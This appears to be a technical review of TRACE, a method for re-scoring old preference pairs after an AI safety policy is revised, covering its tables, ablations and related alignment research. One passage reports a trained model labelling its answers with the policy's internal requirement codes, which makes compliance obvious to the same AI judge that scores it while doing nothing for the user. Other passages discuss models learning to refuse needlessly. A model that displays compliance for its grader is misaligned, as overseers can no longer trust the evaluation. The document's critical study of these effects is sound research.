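One possible cause is the pairs in which both responses violate the policy. The released files for the DPO baselines include these pairs unmarked and in their old order, so DPO would learn to prefer one violation to another. If DPO-Gold excluded them, it would have an advantage. The scores may also come from different datasets. The repository doesn't name the dataset for the table that lists DPO-Gold at 73.8% and TRACE at 70.2%, but TRACE also scored 70.2% on SynthValueBench in the first version.

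A developer's choice of method depends on which model shows the result of re-scoring pairs and running DPO. If it is Naive Oracle DPO, re-scoring needs special training to work well. If it is DPO-Gold, which Sen Sharma and colleagues present as the costly ideal, the simple procedure beats TRACE at the same labelling cost, because GPT-4o has to process every pair in both cases. DPO-Gold would then be the best evidence for plain re-scoring.

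The naive baseline may be unusually weak. U2A, which only suppresses bad responses, scored 55.8%. A version of TRACE that skipped the sorting and suppressed responses in every pair scored 58.1% on Llama. It would be odd if correctly sorted labels made DPO do worse than either. The agreement tables also omit the models' scores before training, so they don't show how much any method improved compliance.

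### One model as teacher and examiner

GPT-4o both sorted the pairs and scored the trained models' compliance. If it misreads a clause during sorting, the trained model learns the misreading, and GPT-4o then marks the result as compliant. Human raters are the only independent check in the experiments, and their comparisons show which model followed the policy best but not how often any model followed it.

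A sample answer in the first version suggests that a model can learn from such a teacher to display its compliance. A user asks for help breaking into a university's grading system, supposedly for a course project. The TRACE model refuses and offers lawful ways to study security, but organises the answer under headings such as "Transparency (R1)" and "Source attribution (R4)". The codes are the revised policy's internal numbers for its requirements, so they make compliance very easy for a grader to spot but are no use to the user.

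The codes probably came from the optional corrections, which a language model wrote with access to the policy. They can hardly have come from the old PKU responses, which predate the policy. The first version reports evaluating TRACE with AI-written corrections that no person had checked. In the released code, corrections are a separate variant of the main program, and the results tables don't identify which setting produced each figure. Some of TRACE's success may therefore come from new responses rather than from re-scoring old ones.

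### Removing one part at a time

Sen Sharma and colleagues also trained Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF with parts of the method removed. MMLU tests general knowledge. The last column gives the failure rate on an adversarial test, where lower is better.

| Version | Policy agreement (%) | MMLU | Adversarial failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRACE | 70.7 | 70.2 | 27.3 |
| No sorting | 58.1 | 70.2 | 24.6 |
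| No drift penalty | 71.5 | 64.1 | 29.8 |
| Equal weights | 62.8 | 69.5 | 32.1 |

The drift penalty has the clearest role. Without it, the model followed the policy slightly more often but scored six points lower on general knowledge. Replacing the gradient weights with equal weights lowered agreement by about eight points. This is better evidence for the gradient weighting than the comparison with Naive Oracle DPO, because the training is otherwise the same.

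Removing the sorting lowered the adversarial failure rate from 27.3% to 24.6%, the same as U2A's, although the project page says that removing any component degrades performance. The model trained without sorting and the U2A model both learned only to suppress responses, so they may have just become more reluctant to answer.

The "no sorting" version doesn't test the main argument for sorting either. Measuring the harm from the False Dichotomy Problem would require reversing every pair whose old chosen response breaks the new rule, then training a model on the result. The "no sorting" version suppresses everything instead, so its 12.6-point loss mostly shows that training toward good responses is useful.

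### Mislabelled pairs

To see how TRACE copes with a worse judge, the researchers changed 10% or 20% of the sorting labels and trained again.

| Labels changed | DPO-Gold (%) | TRACE (%) | U2A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 70.2 | 55.8 |
| 10% | 69.9 | 67.4 | 55.3 |
| 20% | 62.4 | 61.5 | 54.7 |

TRACE lost 8.7 points and DPO-Gold lost 11.4, but TRACE never overtook DPO-Gold. TRACE lost 2.8 of those 8.7 points with the first 10% of changed labels and 5.9 with the next 10%. U2A's score hardly changed, perhaps because it was gaining so little from the labels.

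"None" means no errors beyond GPT-4o's own. If GPT-4o had mislabelled 10% of the pairs, the first row would describe a dataset with 10% errors, and the scoring would treat those errors as correct. The script's name and description suggest that the noise was injected at random, so the table doesn't show how TRACE would respond to a judge that keeps applying an old norm. The slides by Sen Sharma and colleagues mention a comparison with Robust DPO, a loss designed for random errors, but the repository's noise table doesn't include Robust DPO's scores.

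### General ability and adversarial tests

The PKU-SafeRLHF models were also evaluated on four standard tests and two sets of adversarial prompts, labelled A and B here. Test scores are the percentage of correct answers, and the adversarial rows show failure rates averaged over models.

| Test | Before | U2A | TRACE | DPO-Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science) | 31.6 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 32.1 |
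| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 81.4 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Adversarial set A (lower is better) | – | 24.6 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Adversarial set B (lower is better) | – | 21.3 | 19.7 | 12.8 |

TRACE lost 3.2 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an ordinary scene. The loss was well beyond the reported margins of about one point, and it grew to 4.1 points when TRACE was trained on SynthValueBench. HellaSwag is an exception to the claim by Sen Sharma and colleagues, in ICML's lay summary, that TRACE enforced the new values "without hurting everyday performance". In their repository, they acknowledge the 3.2-point loss and call it acceptable in return for better compliance. DPO-Gold's score barely changed, so a policy update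 doesn't have to lower HellaSwag performance this much.

The adversarial results are worse for TRACE. On set A, it failed 27.3% of the time, about 2.5 times as often as DPO-Gold and slightly more often than U2A. On set B, it beat U2A by 1.6 points but still failed about 1.5 times as often as DPO-Gold. In a caption in the first version of the paper, Sen Sharma and colleagues nevertheless call TRACE's resilience "nearly indistinguishable" from full retraining and say U2A has a significant weakness. In their discussion of the results, they more accurately acknowledge that neither method matches DPO-Gold. For a developer whose policy revision concerns dangerous content, TRACE's gap with DPO-Gold is a stronger reason for caution than its loss on HellaSwag.

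### Comparisons still to make

The human ratings give reasonable support to the claim that training that uses an AI judge's verdicts on old pairs can bring a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters closer to a revised policy than suppressing bad answers can. DPO-Gold's results support this claim as well as TRACE's do, if DPO-Gold's labels came from GPT-4o, as the repository describes.

The most useful missing experiment, and one of the easiest to run, is to use the same GPT-4o verdicts to reverse pairs where needed, drop the both-violate pairs as SafeDPO does, and then train with ordinary DPO. If that matched DPO-Gold's 73.8% compliance, the gradient weighting and the separate losses would be unnecessary. People could also relabel a few hundred of the PKU pairs under the revised policy. Neither the repository nor the project page reports how often people agree with GPT-4o's verdicts on those pairs,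 so it's unclear how much of DPO-Gold's remaining 26% non-compliance comes from bad labels.

The prompts in both datasets were chosen for their relevance to safety, so TRACE has not been tested on a general dataset with many unrelated pairs, like the polite email, that a judge might wrongly reverse. If a model became slightly worse at writing emails, standard tests of knowledge and mathematics probably wouldn't detect it.

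The TRACE tables also don't include a method that starts from the revised policy and ignores the old pairs. *PolicyAlign* (2026) has a strong language model write situations in which a new safety policy matters, then trains the model on its own responses to them until it follows the policy. *SpecAlign* (2026) generates new training data directly from a developer's specification. Both address the same delay between a policy edit and an updated model, and could produce a sound answer to the chest pain question, which the old pair lacks.

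## What old responses cannot teach about a new policy

Even if people relabelled every old pair correctly under the revised written policy, the dataset would still be biased, because older models wrote the responses and the developer collected the prompts while the old rules applied. Correct labels can rank only the responses already in the dataset.

### Missing answers, old prompts and misleading features

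Relabeling the chest pain pair cannot add an answer that tells the user to call for emergency help. A pair of acceptable answers can also be useless for a new rule if they don't differ on the point the rule covers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' choices between two medical answers with their ratings of the same answers. On harmlessness, the chosen answer was rated lower in 4.0% of about 5,160 votes, and the two answers tied in 42%. Re-scoring under a rule about harmlessness could reverse the labels in the 4%, but the ties would be useless for that rule except where the rating scale was too coarse to show a real difference.

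Old prompts can also miss cases that matter under the new policy. A team enforcing a ban on medical answers would probably collect questions near the edge of the ban, such as whether advice on vitamins or sore muscles counts as medical. The revised rule's most important distinction is between medical questions that need general information and those that need urgent care. The dataset might hold hundreds of questions about vitamins and hardly any about chest pain. It may also lack adversarial prompts, though this would not explain TRACE's gap with DPO-Gold on them if both models trained on the same prompts.

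The third source of bias is a feature that happens to accompany compliance in the old data. In the painkiller pair, the compliant answer is longer and doesn't refuse. A model could fit the corrected label by learning the medical rule, by learning to write more, or by learning never to refuse. The fever pair doesn't separate these, because the better answer is again the longer one. A model that had learned never to refuse would do well on most medical questions but would also help someone who asked for a lethal dose. To rule out such shortcuts, the developer needs pairs in which a short compliant answer beats a long reckless one, and pairs in which a refusal is right.

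The *PolicyAlign* experiments offer some indirect evidence of a refusal shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned three models on safe answers to prompts that violate a safety policy, and the models' scores on XSTest, which penalises needless refusals, fell by 13 to 19 points. But the scores also fell by 9 to 23 points when the researchers put the policy in the prompt without training the models, so the policy text itself probably caused some of the extra refusals.

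### What the loss leaves undetermined

DPO's loss contains only the responses in the dataset. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives the model that minimises it, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws and that the model can fit them perfectly:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

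Here $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ are the frequencies of response $y$ among the chosen and rejected responses to prompt $x$. If a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones and $\beta$ is 0.1, its probability is multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Real training stops well short of this, but the exponent suggests how a modest association with length or apologies could become a strong tendency. For a response that appears in no pair, the fraction is 0/0, so the loss doesn't determine its probability.

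The same paper proves that a step of DPO training leaves the probability of a response unchanged if that response is not in the preference data. This is exactly true only if training adjusts each response separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for every response. Its probabilities must also sum to one, so when both answers in a pair lose probability, as often happens with DPO, other answers gain it. Which ones gain depends on how the model generalises.

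Theorists measure the problem with a coverage ratio. If $\mu$ is the distribution of old responses and $\pi$ is the model the developer wants, the ratio is

$$C(\pi)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the desired model would give a particular answer to the chest pain question half the time, and the old models gave it once in a thousand responses. The ratio for that answer is 500, and 500 pairs on the question, which hold 1,000 responses, would contain it about once. A language model gives every text some probability, so the ratio is always finite, but it can be so large that it is infinite for practical purposes.

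In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved that DPO needs a bounded ratio for every model it might produce, not only the one the developer wants. They assume the old responses came from the reference model. If no ratio exceeds $C$, and the learned scores have an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on those responses, the trained model falls short of the best one by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without such a bound, some model can fit the data equally well and still be infinitely bad by the training objective.

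The proof uses three responses, of which the reference model produces only two. Those two could be the refusal and the advice to sleep it off. If a model scores both slightly too low, the leftover probability can go to the third response. With $\beta = 0.1$, scores that are 0.01 too low leave $1-e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5%, for an answer that nobody has judged. The penalty for drifting from the reference model is then infinite, because the reference model never produces that answer. DPO does not detect this because it never samples from the trained model. The proof shows that such a model exists, but it does not show that training will produce one.

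Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs weaker coverage than DPO, because its penalty for drifting from the reference model applies to answers the model writes during training. Song and colleagues therefore combined DPO on old pairs with a drift penalty on new responses. On summaries, this raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% with DPO alone to 50.5%. The method is appealing for re-scoring because the new responses need no labels. After a policy change, however, the penalty favours refusing medical questions if the reference model has always refused them.

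Later work changed the penalty or the sampling. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared penalty, which makes training more cautious about answers the data barely support. According to *SquareχPO* (2025), this method needs the old responses to cover only the desired model, whereas DPO needs them to cover all candidate models. This would help a developer who has plenty of sound medical answers but few examples of each possible bad answer, though it would not help with the chest pain pair.

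*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that any method using only old responses, including responses from a different model, needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. If the developer samples new responses from the model after each round of DPO, about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ pairs are enough, because each round brings the model's answers closer to the desired ones. Lowering the error from 0.1 to 0.01 thus takes 100 times as many old pairs but only twice as many new ones. The proof assumes a simple kind of model and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the rates are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

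### Generalising beyond the pairs

Poor coverage doesn't always lead to poor behaviour. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features and made 10,000 pairs from half of them. The best response appeared in no pair, yet both DPO and reinforcement learning made it more probable, because its features had been preferred in other responses. When they repeated this with 500 responses that shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of their quality.

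A language model is much closer to the first case. Pairs about headaches and fevers could teach it that information and warning signs both help, and it could plausibly combine the two when someone asks about a rash. The same lessons may fail on chest pain, where the right answer tells the person to call for help before giving any information.

Even when the dataset contains every kind of answer, their proportions can affect the result. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed IPO, the fixed-gap relative of DPO. Apart from the reference model's influence, IPO ranks each response by its average win rate against the responses in the data. Suppose a careful medical answer beats both a brisk answer and a refusal 60% of the time, because some judges dislike its length, and the brisk answer beats the refusal 95% of the time. If 90% of the old responses are refusals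 and 5% are of each other kind, the careful answer's average win rate is about 60%, against 90% for the brisk one. IPO will then favour the brisk answer, even though the careful one wins both of its direct comparisons. This reversal can't happen if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out such a combination of win rates.

### Old and newly sampled responses compared

Re-scoring would not be worth the effort it saves if old responses were always inferior to new ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. They used PairRM to label both the old UltraFeedback responses and new ones from the model in training, so only the responses differed. They trained each model with two rounds of DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

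| Model | Start | Old | New | Old, then old | Old, then new | New, then old | New, then new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

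Llama did better with new responses at every stage, and a second round of training on old ones added almost nothing. The three weakest models did better with old responses every time, though several of the differences are small. In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from old responses as from new ones, but after training on the old ones, it gained far more from new ones.

Sun and colleagues explain this by two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere, while a stronger model already produces good answers and gains more from learning to choose among them. To separate the effects of quality and novelty, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama, which were better than the old responses but less varied. In the first round, the Llama responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the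 old responses. After a round on old responses, the Llama responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more old responses.

This is good evidence that old responses can be worth keeping, but UltraFeedback is a favourable example because its answers came from 17 models, including GPT-4. A company's own old pairs may come from a few versions of one model under one set of rules, in which case they would offer neither variety nor better answers than the current model can write.

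Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, make a different case for reusing responses. They suppose that DPO mostly changes how a model ranks its likely answers and has little effect on what those answers contain. If so, re-ranking existing responses during training can replace repeated sampling. They trained a small classifier on the model's activations to update the confidence in each label during training. On three sets of harmful prompts, Llama 2 7B gave toxic answers at an average rate of 25.7% with ordinary DPO, 21.4% with re-ranking and 17.1% with repeated sampling. Re-ranking closed half of the gap between ordinary DPO and repeated sampling, using about 1/300 of the computation that repeated sampling needed.

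On Qwen2.5-7B, re-ranking closed about 60% of the gap. This estimate uses 7.2%, the average of the six reported re-ranking scores. The paper prints that average as 5.9%, which would make the improvement larger. On Llama 2 13B, re-ranking improved on DPO by only about one point. Some of the gain may also come from the initial sampling, because Deng and colleagues first sampled responses from the starting model, while their DPO baseline used the original dataset. Their assumption is least plausible after a rule reversal, because a model that has always refused medical questions has to change the content of its answers, not just their order.

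### How the choice of pairs changes the result

New responses aren't automatically more useful either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* collected answers to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models, then compared ways of choosing which two answers to pair. For most methods, a language model rated the two answers on four qualities, and the one with the higher average was labeled as preferred. The paper then used each dataset to train one model with DPO and a separate reward model. Before preference training, the starting model averaged 50.6 on four benchmarks and 29.0 on a reward-model benchmark. The table shows gains over these scores in percentage points.

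| How the pairs were chosen | Gain with DPO | Gain as reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| UltraFeedback's method, new responses | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Highest-rated against lowest-rated | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With UltraFeedback's own method of choosing pairs, responses from newer models gave almost the same results as the original ones. Pairing a good answer with a clearly worse one did improve results. DRTS and DeltaUCB find such pairs by predicting the quality of every candidate, with an estimate of the uncertainty, so the judge rates only two answers per prompt. With DPO, DRTS beat the original pairs by 9.0 points and DeltaUCB beat them by 8.3. For reward models, DRTS led by 1.7 points and DeltaUCB by 4.4, and the team treats differences below 2 points as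 insignificant.

DeltaQwen uses no judge and always marks the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It gave the largest average gain with DPO, mostly because of one chat benchmark. On the other three, its average gain was 7.7 points, compared with 8.3 for DRTS. But a reward model trained on its pairs scored 19.5 points lower than one trained on the original pairs, which the team attributes to a lack of diversity. A reward model trained only on these pairs could fit them by recognising the larger model's style, which would not help it judge other models' answers. Re-scored medical pairs carry a similar risk if every chosen answer is informative and every rejected one is a refusal.

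On prompts from the collection that Skywork curated for training reward models, the original pairs produced better reward models than any of the newly built sets, although the new pairs still did better with DPO. A developer who needs a reward model and has a carefully built dataset therefore has less reason to replace the responses.

The written policy stayed the same in all of these comparisons, so they show when old responses are good enough under a constant standard. A policy change can only make those responses less suitable, and how much less depends on whether the old models ever produced what the new rule requires.

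### Finding and filling the gaps

A developer can start by counting the both-violate pairs for each kind of question, because an overall share of 2% could include every question about an emergency. If people check 30 emergency pairs and find no compliant answer, up to about 10% of all emergency pairs could still contain one. The count also does not measure quality, and a compliant answer may be barely adequate. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that, on UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen answers from the second-lowest of five quality levels to the best raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best answers as chosen, varying the rejected answers changed the win rate by only about three points.

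Sun and colleagues offer a quick test of whether to sample new responses. For each prompt, a judge compares two new responses with two old ones. If the new ones win more than half the comparisons, the developer trains on new responses. At the start, new responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test predicted the better choice for all three. It failed once, for Zephyr after a round of training on new responses, when new responses won 58% but old ones gave the larger gain. For re-scoring, the judge should read the revised policy, and the developer should run the test separately on each affected subject.

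If the current model still follows the old rule, it will answer the chest pain question with another refusal, so sampling from it isn't enough. The developer can include the revised policy in the prompt while generating answers, then leave it out of the training pair. TRACE fills gaps in a similar way with AI-written corrections. Some of the new answers should be rejected ones, because if new answers are always preferred to old ones, the model could learn to imitate the newer style instead of following the rule.

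No published experiment seems to have tested sampling new responses only where existing ones give poor coverage after a policy change. The nearest evidence is in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which replaced part of a dataset with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained. When the chosen responses were good, replacing 10% of the dataset raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% did no better. The gain was about two points when the chosen responses were poor. A small number of new responses can therefore help, but new rejected responses don't make up for poor chosen ones.

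Chen and colleagues proved that when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples, its behaviour can swing back and forth or collapse onto a few answers, depending on how much of the data is new and how often the developer updates the reference model. A pair's usefulness also changes during training. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) ranked 4,134 pairs by their value to training at three points in one run, and the correlation between the early and late rankings was below 0.5, so the old pairs that looked best before training may be a poor choice halfway through.

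A reward model can also become outdated as the language model's answers change. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) update the reward model on pairs that label the newly trained model's answer as better than its predecessor's. A Llama 3 8B model reached 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2 this way, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model. Part of that lead was present after the first round, before the reward model changed. After a policy edit, the method would also need a judge to check the answers against the policy, since the newer answer is better only if training has brought the model closer to the revised policy.

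*PolicyAlign* uses no old responses and starts from AI-written prompts that violate the new safety policy. The model being trained answers each prompt twice, once with the policy in its context and once without. The method keeps the prompts for which the model, when not given the policy, assigns a much higher probability to the answer it wrote without the policy than to the policy-guided one. During training, the model writes an answer without the policy, and a frozen copy that is given the policy supplies the probabilities for each next word. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

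On Qwen2.5-7B, *PolicyAlign* lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 31.5% to 7.0%, compared with 19.3% for putting the policy in the prompt and 8.0% for fine-tuning on safe demonstrations. Fine-tuning on demonstrations also lowered the average on three tests of general ability from 43.8 to 38.0, while *PolicyAlign* raised it slightly, to 44.6. The XSTest score fell from 94.4 to 88.8 with *PolicyAlign*, a sign of more needless refusals, though it fell further with both alternatives.

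The method would need different prompts for the medical revision. All of its training prompts are requests for something the policy forbids, whereas the medical rule mostly requires answers that the old model withheld. A developer could generate ordinary medical questions, and the filter should favour those the old model refuses, because the new policy changes the model's behaviour most on those questions. The results also don't show whether training from the policy text beats re-scoring, because none of the baselines used re-scored old pairs.
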